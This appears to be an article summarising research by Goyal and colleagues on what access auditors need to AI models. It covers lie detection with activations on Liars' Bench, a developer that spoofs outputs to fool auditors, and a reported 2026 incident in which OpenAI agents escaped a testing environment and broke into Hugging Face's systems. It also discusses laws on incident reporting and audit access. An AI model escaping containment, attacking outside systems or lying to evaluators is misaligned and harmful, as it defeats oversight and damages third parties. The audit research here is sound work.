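In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The developer chose a similar input for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. An auditor who received only the prediction did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however much data or compute they had. Averaged over all budgets, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first hidden layer added 0.05.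 More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

Access mattered most here, but even with access to every layer, the average AUROC was about 0.69, which still leaves many errors. The dishonest developer also took all its numbers from one genuine run of the model. Goyal and colleagues didn't test a developer who tried to make the activations look right for the original input.

The third task used Liars' Bench and four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The auditor had to separate honest replies from lies that the models had told under instruction. The average AUROCs were roughly:

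| Auditor can read | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Auditing with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts worked slightly better than auditing with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a developer might be able to share one layer and keep the rest private without harming this particular audit. But full access added 0.21 for Mistral, which also gained from deeper layers, and only 0.08 for Gemma, so a rule based on one model could give auditors too little access to another.

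The average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from training. Adding more training examples of the original lies often reduced performance on the new kinds slightly further. Giving the auditor more hidden layers also made detection worse for one kind, in which a model picks a wrong answer to a harmful question. As with earlier deception probes, the auditor may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which the activations can reflect even when the auditor isn't given the instruction. If so, the large benefit of the first hidden layer is partly an artefact of the test.

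This study is a reason not to treat access as a single scale on which more is always better. It tested only reading activations, so it doesn't settle how much access auditors should have. The simulated auditors couldn't steer the model, choose their next query after seeing an answer, or search the training data. Casper and others base much of their case for deeper access on those abilities.

### The Hugging Face investigation

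In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published a report in August. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

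METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Access to the model could have helped to check this claim about motive. With text access alone, the investigators could have put the model back in the same situation, changed what it knew about the scoring, and seen whether it still attacked. With access to activations, they could also have looked for representations of the scorer at the points where agents decided to break in. Neither method would have been conclusive, but without them the investigators had to rely on records of what the agents had already done and written.

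The six-day limit also mattered. A probe takes little computing power to train, but deciding what to label and ruling out other explanations can take weeks. Even full access to the weights might not have helped much unless OpenAI had already built the dictionaries and other tools.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition of these incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation and didn't trigger the requirement. A duty to report an incident also doesn't give an investigator access to the model.

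Article 92 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover remote access to a model's activations, but it doesn't mention this specifically. Only the Commission holds this power, so independent researchers can't use the article to demand access.

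Auditors need much less access for some legally required audits. For example, the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools compare outcomes between groups. Goyal and colleagues' fairness experiment suggests that auditors with enough outputs can make such a comparison without activations. The case for access to model internals would be stronger if a law required auditors to check for hidden objectives or deception. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, proposes audit requirements for companies developing the most advanced models.

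Developers can also grant access voluntarily by bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. Anthropic announced a partnership of this kind with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Embedded evaluators could use internal tools without the model's weights leaving the company, and could stay long enough to learn how the tools fail. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a few evaluators with deep access may be less independent than more outside auditors with shallower access. How useful an embedded audit is to the public will depend on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can pick their own questions, and whether they can publish results the developer dislikes.
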